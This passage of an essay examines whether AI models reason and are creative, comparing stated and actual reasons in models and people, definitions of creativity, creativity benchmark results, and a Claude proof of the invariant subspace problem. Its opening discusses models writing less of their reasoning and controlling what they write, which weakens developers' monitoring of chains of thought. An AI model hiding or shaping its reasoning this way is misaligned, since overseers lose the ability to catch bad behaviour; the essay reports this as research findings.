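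Wang and colleagues worry about safety, because developers read chains of thought to catch bad behaviour. Their results also matter for the definition of reasoning, though they aren't evidence that models don't reason. A chess player who needs to move the pieces less as she improves hasn't stopped thinking ahead. But as models write down less of what they do, and control more of what they write, experiments on the text will provide less evidence about how they reach their answers, and researchers will depend more on traces of the network's internal activity. The trend isn't inevitable, since *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes a training method that substantially restored the link between text and behaviour in models that had lost it.

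### How well people report their own reasoning

If a mismatch between stated and actual reasons showed that a system doesn't reason, it would show the same about people. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie them together. The cords were too far apart for a person to reach one while holding the other. The solution was to tie a weight to one and set it swinging. When people were stuck, Maier brushed against a cord in passing to make it sway, and many of them found the solution within a minute. When he asked how they had thought of it, fewer than a third mentioned the swaying cord. One of them, a psychology professor, reported picturing monkeys swinging from trees.

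This is very similar to the experiments with hints. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected such cases in 1977 and added their own. They asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% chose the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people often explain their choices by guessing at a sensible reason.

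Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to do the same with addition. When it added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, it described the method taught in school, which involves carrying the one.

People also fall short of the general-rule definition. In a task devised by Peter Wason, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". Testing the rule requires turning over A and 7, but usually fewer than one person in ten chooses those two. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave 40 students a rule with the same logical form, that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Of these students, 29 chose correctly, and none did so on the abstract version. If one general rule had been guiding them, the change from letters to beer shouldn't have mattered so much.

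The comparison has limits. Most people can usually check a calculation they have written down and notice that it doesn't work, unlike a model whose text misled the reader about a cosine. Misreporting the cause of a choice between identical stockings is also less serious than misreporting the steps of an argument. But the comparison rules out any standard that requires reasoning to be fully reported or unaffected by changes of content.

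### A verdict for each definition

By the output definition, leading models reason in mathematics at a level few people reach. In other fields, whether they reason depends on their results in each one, which is harder to judge where conclusions can't be checked automatically.

On the causal definition, models reason on some occasions and not on others. The steps clearly caused the answer in the Texas experiment and the sentence about binary digits, but clearly didn't in the cosine example. It is therefore better to ask whether particular steps produced a particular answer than whether a model reasons in general.

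The evidence on the general-rule definition is the most out of date. The GPT models of 2023 and 2024 didn't reliably apply their rules to shuffled alphabets or ignore irrelevant clauses, so it was reasonable then to doubt that they had general rules at all. Current models satisfy the definition in mathematics, where they apply known methods to problems nobody had solved. It is uncertain whether they also satisfy it in matters such as planning a wedding. A critic who requires that a change of content never affect accuracy would also have to deny that most people reason.

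It is still unclear whether models reason under the taking definition, partly because philosophers disagree about what taking is. If it is a belief about every step, the regress makes it doubtful that anyone reasons. If it is a conscious appreciation that the premises support the conclusion, the answer depends on whether models are conscious. Researchers could test the weaker requirement suggested by Hlobil's paradox by looking for an internal state that represents a step as sound, altering it, and seeing whether the model withdraws the conclusion. They would also need to rule out that the model had merely learned to write "wait, that's wrong" where a careful person would.

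## Creativity: whether a creative product needs a creative agent

A proof that passes the checkers is correct no matter who or what wrote it. Creativity may be different, because people often change their minds about whether something is creative when they learn how it came about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) gives the example of a captivating arrangement of stones on a beach. If we think someone laid them out, we may call the arrangement creative. If we then learn that wind and waves moved them there, we can still enjoy looking at it, but some philosophers say we have to stop calling it creative.

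### Original and effective

Psychologists' standard definition of creativity usually requires something to be both original and effective. This excludes a random string of letters, which may be new but is useless, and a copied door key, which is useful but not new. *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity* points out that the definition leaves open which context and norms to use in measuring originality and effectiveness, and whether anyone has to judge these two qualities.

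The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes what is new to its maker from what is new in history. Newton's calculus was creative even if Leibniz invented it first, because Newton didn't copy it. Anything new in history must also be new to its maker, but the reverse doesn't hold.

Her distinction matters for reports of AI discoveries. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao has tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and that 14 of them were already in earlier papers. Those 14 weren't new in history, but they may have been new to the model if it worked them out for itself, as Newton did. If it reproduced them from papers in its training data, they weren't new in either sense.

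Philosophers also disagree about whether a creative thing must be valuable. A swindler's bookkeeping can be creative although it harms his investors, so Berys Gaut requires only that a creative thing be good of its kind. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird reject even this requirement. They imagine an elaborate new torture device that fails as a method of torture because it kills its victims at once, but they say it could still be creative. If they are right, a benchmark that gives no credit for useless ideas will miss some creativity.

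The standard definition fits products best, but we also call people creative. Boden treats a person's creativity as an ability to come up with creative things. Gaut and others think ability isn't enough, because someone who could write good stories but never does when she has the chance isn't a creative person. They see creativity as a disposition that includes the motivation to use the ability. A language model writes a story whenever someone asks for one, so it has a kind of disposition, but it is hard to say what would count as its motivation. A model might therefore make creative things without being creative in the way a person is.

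### Lucky accidents and sunsets

The intentional agency condition adds that something counts as creative only if an agent produced it intentionally. In *Creativity Reconsidered*, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) collect the main arguments for this condition before rejecting it. In the best known argument, from Gaut, you knock over some paints in a studio, and they spill onto a canvas and make a beautiful, original painting. The painting meets the standard definition, but you haven't been creative.

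Elliot Samuel Paul and Dustin Stokes add that if someone watching a sunset said "This sunset is creative", we would think they were talking nonsense. Paul and Stokes say that when people have to justify calling something creative, they typically describe how someone made it. "Creative" is also a term of praise, and we don't praise people for things they aren't responsible for.

The spilled paint example is a good reason to exclude luck, but something can be unintended without being lucky. The philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan compares a neural network to a guitar tuned to an open chord. The notes harmonise when you strum it, and this is no accident even if you didn't intend it. He thinks training tunes a network much as experience tunes a songwriter, so both can produce good work that is neither planned nor accidental. The sunset example is less helpful for deciding whether an agent's work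 has to be intentional to be creative, because a sunset isn't the work of an agent.

The condition also needs careful wording, since nobody can fully intend a creative product in advance. For example, a poet who knew every word of her poem would already have composed it. Gaut accepts this and says that a creator must start out partly ignorant of the result or of how to reach it. The intention can therefore only be general, such as to write a good poem about rain, which makes the condition easier for a machine to meet. In Harding and Sharadin's sense, a model is trying to write a poem about rain if that aim explains its text better than any other aim does.

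Pearson and colleagues give a stricter version of the condition, which requires the agent to act on goals that it consciously represents and desires. Under this version, we can't say whether a model qualifies without knowing whether it is conscious. The stricter version could also exclude some human work, since many artists start without a clear idea of what they are making and can't explain afterwards how they did it.

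Some defenders of the condition reply that the intention behind an AI system's work belongs to people, such as its programmers or the user who typed the request. But Pope Julius II intended Michelangelo to paint the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel, and nobody credits the pope with its creativity. A user who asks for a poem about rain is in a similar position, and the programmers don't know that anyone will ask for one.

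### A new condition for new machines

Mark Runco, a psychologist who co-wrote a well-known 2012 article on the standard definition of creativity, argued in 2023 that AI had made it necessary to update the definition. He discussed adding surprise, value, authenticity and intentionality, and considered the last two the most useful for distinguishing human creativity from a machine's. AI output may be original and effective, but he thinks it lacks authenticity and intentionality, and he suggests calling it "artificial creativity". The phrase is ambiguous, because it could mean a real kind of creativity, as artificial light is real light, or only an imitation, like artificial flowers.

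A critic could suspect Runco of choosing his conditions to get the answer he wanted. The philosopher Imre Lakatos described mathematicians who did this to protect Euler's formula, in which a solid's corners minus its edges plus its faces always equal 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, which gives 2. A solid shaped like a picture frame has 16, 32 and 16, which gives 0. Some mathematicians replied that a picture frame isn't a proper solid, a move Lakatos called monster-barring. This saved the formula, but the mathematicians who asked how the frame differed learned more, because they found a general formula that allows for holes.

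A new condition isn't monster-barring just because AI prompted it. Until recently, nearly everything that anyone wanted to call creative came from a person, so nobody needed to specify whether the person was essential. This left the standard definition with what Waismann called open texture. Gaut defended the intentional agency condition in 2010, before today's generative AI, and it also explains our reaction to the spilled paint, a case that doesn't involve machines.

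Runco's proposal is easier to criticise, because he recommends authenticity and intentionality for their usefulness in telling people and machines apart. It is fair to test these criteria on people too. A copywriter who thinks up a brilliant slogan for a product she despises isn't being authentic, but most of us would call the slogan creative. In one of psychologists' own tests, the alternate uses test, people list unusual uses for an object such as a brick, and researchers score the list without asking whether it is authentic. If authenticity is necessary for creativity, those scores have never been enough to show that a person is creative, and if it is necessary only for machines, the definition has an anthropocentric bias.

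Authenticity and intention may still matter for other purposes, such as deciding who deserves a literary prize. A jury can consider them explicitly without making them part of the definition of "creative".

### Creative ability instead of intention

Pearson and colleagues want to drop the intentional agency condition, partly because people increasingly call AI creative. They found that the phrase "creative AI" became much more common in Google's collection of scanned books from about 2017, with a similar rise in online news. They admit that some of the writers may be denying that AI is creative. The phrase can also mean AI for creative work, as in "creative software". Both counts stop in 2022, and many phrases containing "AI" probably became more common in those years. Their better evidence is that several philosophers call AI creative while explicitly denying that it has conscious intentions,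 so these philosophers aren't mistaking it for a conscious agent.

In place of the condition, Pearson and colleagues put creative ability. On their account, a system is creative if its internal organisation has caused at least one new and valuable product and could produce more without relying on chance. We can't observe this organisation directly, so we have to infer it. They describe six kinds of evidence:

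- The system has succeeded repeatedly.
- Its results are hard to predict but not random.
- It intended to do something and then did it.
- It can explain afterwards what it did and why.
- Someone designed it to produce such things.
- It adapts when it meets an obstacle.

None of these is necessary. On this account, intention matters because it is good evidence of ability, especially in people, but a system can have the ability without intention. This makes creativity much like one of Cronbach and Meehl's constructs. The account also deals well with the spilled paint, because even if the person who knocked it over is a gifted painter, her gift didn't cause the picture.

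Pearson and colleagues count evolution as creative because it has produced new and useful organisms for billions of years. But they also say that a creative system must be able to produce things "in a goal-directed (i.e., non-random) fashion", which treats having a goal and not being random as the same thing. Natural selection isn't random, since it favours whatever helps an organism reproduce, but it has no goal, and elsewhere they call it blind. Evolution is therefore creative only if not being random is enough, in which case they don't need to mention goals.

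They deny that a monkey at a typewriter is creative, even if it occasionally writes a good poem. Random typing would produce one far less often than "occasionally" suggests, since a typist choosing at random from 26 letters and a space has about one chance in 10⁴⁰ of producing a particular line of 28 characters. But a program could generate random strings and print only those that a checker accepts as proofs of theorems not yet in its library. Every theorem would be new and correct, and the program would have a goal in the thin sense that Pearson and colleagues allow for software. Most people still wouldn't call the program creative. The account can agree, but only because nearly all the theorems would be worthless, such as 4,817 + 3,206 = 8,023.

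Evolution differs from this program because each generation starts from earlier successes. Pearson and colleagues could usefully add this to their list of evidence.

An author with a single work seems to lack the record that evolution has. Pearson and colleagues discuss Emily Brontë, who published poems but only one novel, *Wuthering Heights*. They say that she planned it carefully, that writing it took innumerable smaller creative feats, and that she could almost certainly have produced more if she had lived longer. Yet they deny that a machine would be creative if it made one painting and then broke down, even though it might also have made more if it had kept working. The difference must be that we know enough about Brontë to rule out a fluke but know nothing about the machine. If engineers took the machine apart and found a mechanism that could have produced other good paintings, we should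 treat the two cases alike.

### One factor behind 67 datasets

If creativity is an ability, one good poem is weak evidence of it, and researchers should test a system on many different tasks. Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) did this in *AGC-Bench*, on a much larger scale than earlier studies. They screened 3,101 papers, identified 497 creativity benchmarks, and analysed the scores of 83 models on 67 text datasets. The datasets cover six domains: brainstorming, problem solving, science and technology, stories, figurative language, and humour. One task is to free a jammed metal desk drawer using objects such as a keyring, a pair of pyjamas and a paint roller. Claude Opus 4.7 came first overall, but Kimi K2.5 led in problem solving and a version of Claude Opus 4.6 led in figurative language.

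Models that did well in one domain tended to do well in the others. A single factor explained 81.5% of the variation in the six domain scores, with loadings between 0.87 and 0.94. Beaty and colleagues call this factor C, by analogy with the general factor of intelligence.

Beaty and colleagues' 81.5% applies to domain averages, and averaging makes scores look more unified than they are. Suppose each domain had 11 datasets, and any two datasets correlated at only 0.25, whether or not they shared a domain. The domain averages would then correlate at 0.79, and one factor would explain 82% of their variation but only 26% of the variation across individual datasets. A model's results may therefore vary much more from task to task than the 81.5% suggests. CreativityPrism, an earlier study of 17 models on nine tasks, found that scores were more closely related within domains than across them.

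Beaty and colleagues also tested whether C just measured reasoning or knowledge. The overall creativity score had a rank correlation of 0.55 with letter-string analogies in shuffled alphabets and 0.62 with a test of general knowledge. They then removed the variation in each domain score that the analogy scores could predict, and one factor still explained 76.8% of the remaining variation.

So C isn't simply skill at letter puzzles. But a correlation of about 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation, so removing that shared variation was unlikely to eliminate the factor. The creativity score correlated more strongly, at 0.77, with a broad index of knowledge, reasoning, coding and other abilities. Controlling for that index would be a tougher test of whether creativity is separate from general ability.

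### Telling a model to be creative

Researchers can also learn what a test measures by changing one condition and checking whether the scores change. Beaty and colleagues gave 18 models the same five tasks twice, telling them once to be creative and once to be effective. The average gain from the creative instruction over the effective one was 1.40 times the standard deviation of the gains. If the gains followed a bell curve, about 92% of models would improve. Turning on reasoning in ten models had a much smaller effect by the same measure, 0.34, which corresponds to about 63% improving.

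This is fairly good evidence that the five tasks don't just measure reasoning. However, a program scored the answers' novelty and diversity based on the meanings of their words, and a model trying to be creative will probably choose more unusual words. AI judges accepted 99.4% of the answers as valid, but a valid answer can still be poor.

A benchmark whose prompts don't call for creativity may underestimate what a model can do, since the same model does better when told what to aim for. People's ideas also become more original when researchers tell them to be creative. These findings could lend some support to the intentional agency condition, because both people and models seem to do more original work when originality is the aim. But they show only that an aim helps, not that it has to be conscious.

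### People and models on five tasks

Beaty and colleagues compared 201 people with 80 models on the same tasks. Both had to think of unusual uses for objects, suggest scientific ideas, solve design problems, complete metaphors and write short stories. The best person scored 0.65 and the best model, a version of Kimi K2, scored 0.53. This is weak evidence that the most creative people are ahead of the most creative models, because the best of 201 will tend to beat the best of 80 even if the two groups are equally good. People also made up about the same share of the top 30 as of the whole sample.

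The researchers conclude that creativity is more general in models than in people. Cronbach's alpha across the five tasks was 0.64 for models and 0.42 for people, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. With five tasks, those values imply an average correlation between two tasks of about 0.26 for models and 0.13 for people, so in both groups success on one task only weakly predicts success on another. Any general factor here is much weaker than the strong single factor across domains, probably in part because these scores don't average over many datasets.

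A model's rank can also differ sharply between the two sets of tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash came 14th on the large benchmark and last of 80 on the five tasks. Ministral 8B, a small model, came 69th on the benchmark and 3rd on the tasks. It may have a talent that the benchmark doesn't measure, or it may write odd answers that the scoring program can't distinguish from good ideas.

Older tests of divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas, have a similar weakness. In one, test takers name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. A program that picked nouns at random from a dictionary would probably score well, though it couldn't tell a good idea from a bad one. Beaty and colleagues cite several studies that gave such tests to models, including *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, 2026). These studies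 generally found that the leading models matched or beat the average person but fell short of the most creative people.

### What AI judges and training text may add

Language models scored the answers for 24 of the benchmarks in AGC-Bench. The three judges differed in how leniently they scored, and Beaty and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but such a correction can't remove any bias toward certain kinds of answers that all the judges share.

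Other data suggest that AI judges favor AI writing. In a separate collection of 718 short stories, human raters gave stories by people an average of 2.93 out of 5 and stories by GPT-4 an average of 2.94. An AI judge gave the human stories 3.09 and the GPT-4 stories 3.92. AGC-Judge, which Beaty and colleagues trained to imitate their three corrected judges, gave them 2.47 and 2.98. On the five tasks, AGC-Judge rated models' answers 11.4 points higher than people's on a scale from 10 to 50. When the researchers added a warning about the bias and identified who had written each answer, the gap narrowed to 7.4 points. Some of that gap may be real, since the models may have given better answers than people filling in an online test.

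If judges prefer a certain style, models that write in it will do well on stories, jokes and metaphors alike, which could help produce a general factor. This preference can't be the whole explanation, because one factor also explained 73.6% of the variation on datasets scored by formulas. One factor explained 85.5% on datasets scored by AI judges, so a preference shared by the judges may have contributed to the higher figure.

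Shared training text may also contribute, as it may to the general factor in models' scores on other benchmarks. Models learn from web pages that include many published creativity tests and people's answers to them. A model with better recall could then do well in every domain by repeating ideas that were new neither in history nor to the model. The automatic scores wouldn't reveal this, because they don't measure whether an idea has appeared before. Researchers could search the training text for the models' answers, but few developers publish that text.

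### The invariant subspace problem

A recent result in mathematics avoids most of these problems with scoring. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem.

The problem concerns linear operators, which are rules that move the points of a space while preserving sums and multiples. One such rule doubles horizontal distances and triples vertical ones. It moves most points off the line that joined them to the origin, but points on the horizontal axis stay on that axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace. Every linear operator on a complex space of finite dimension two or higher has such a subspace.

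Mathematicians wanted to know whether the same is true in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space. Its points can be endless lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes add up to a finite total. One operator on this space shifts every number along by one place and puts a 0 at the front. Lists that begin with 0 still begin with 0 afterwards, so they form an invariant subspace. They asked whether every bounded operator (one that never stretches lengths by more than a fixed factor) has a closed invariant subspace (one that contains all its limit points) other than the zero point and the whole space.

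Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts earlier attempts at the problem. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read found operators with no invariant subspace in more general spaces. In 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that every operator on a Hilbert space has one, but they withdrew it because of a gap they couldn't close. Enflo claimed the same answer in 2023. Claude proved the opposite by constructing an operator without one. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that three independent programs accepted the proof and that the formal statement matches the Hilbert-space problem.

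An internal Claude model found the argument on 14 November. Nine days earlier, while working on the problem, it had read a construction from an October result by OpenAI on a related, more modest question. OpenAI's construction kept certain blocks of the operator separate, whereas Claude's linked copies of the same block through small perturbations. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the argument and worked with Claude on how to present it.

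The construction is creative by the standard definition, because it answers the question and nobody had found such an operator before. The model therefore can't simply have recalled it. The construction is still creative even though it draws on OpenAI's work, since mathematicians routinely adapt one another's methods.

Boden calls creativity combinatorial when it joins old ideas, exploratory when it finds new possibilities within existing rules, and transformational when it changes the rules, as the inventors of non-Euclidean geometry did. Claude's construction looks combinatorial or exploratory, so she would probably not call it transformational, her highest category, but most published mathematics doesn't change the rules of its field either. El Comercio's *Si la IA resuelve por sí sola problemas complejos* (2026) quotes critics who saw no "leap of creativity" when an OpenAI model solved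 an equation from 1845, and they might say the same of Claude's construction.

Whether the model meets the intentional agency condition depends on how strictly we read it. If an intention only has to explain what a system did, the model had one. It worked towards a proof for at least nine days, read a relevant construction and used a different method to join the blocks, which is very different from accidentally spilling paint. If the intention has to be conscious, nobody knows whether the construction is creative, although the mathematician Cătălin Badea has already published a walkthrough of it. To justify calling it creative, a mathematician could point to how it joins the blocks without mentioning the author's state of mind. This weakens Paul and Stokes's argument about how people justify calling something creative, at least in mathematics.

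Runco would call the result artificial creativity. But authenticity is a poor test of mathematics. We may value a poem for expressing its author's feelings, but we don't judge Newton's or Leibniz's calculus by how sincere its author was.

On Pearson and colleagues' account, the question is whether a model that has solved a famous open problem could do something similar again. A correct proof is very unlikely to be a fluke, and Claude's contributions to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis are further evidence of this ability, though a different version of the model may have made them. It would also help to know how often the model fails. If it solved one of three famous problems it tried, we could expect more such results soon. If it solved one of a thousand, it would still have some creative ability, but a much less reliable one.
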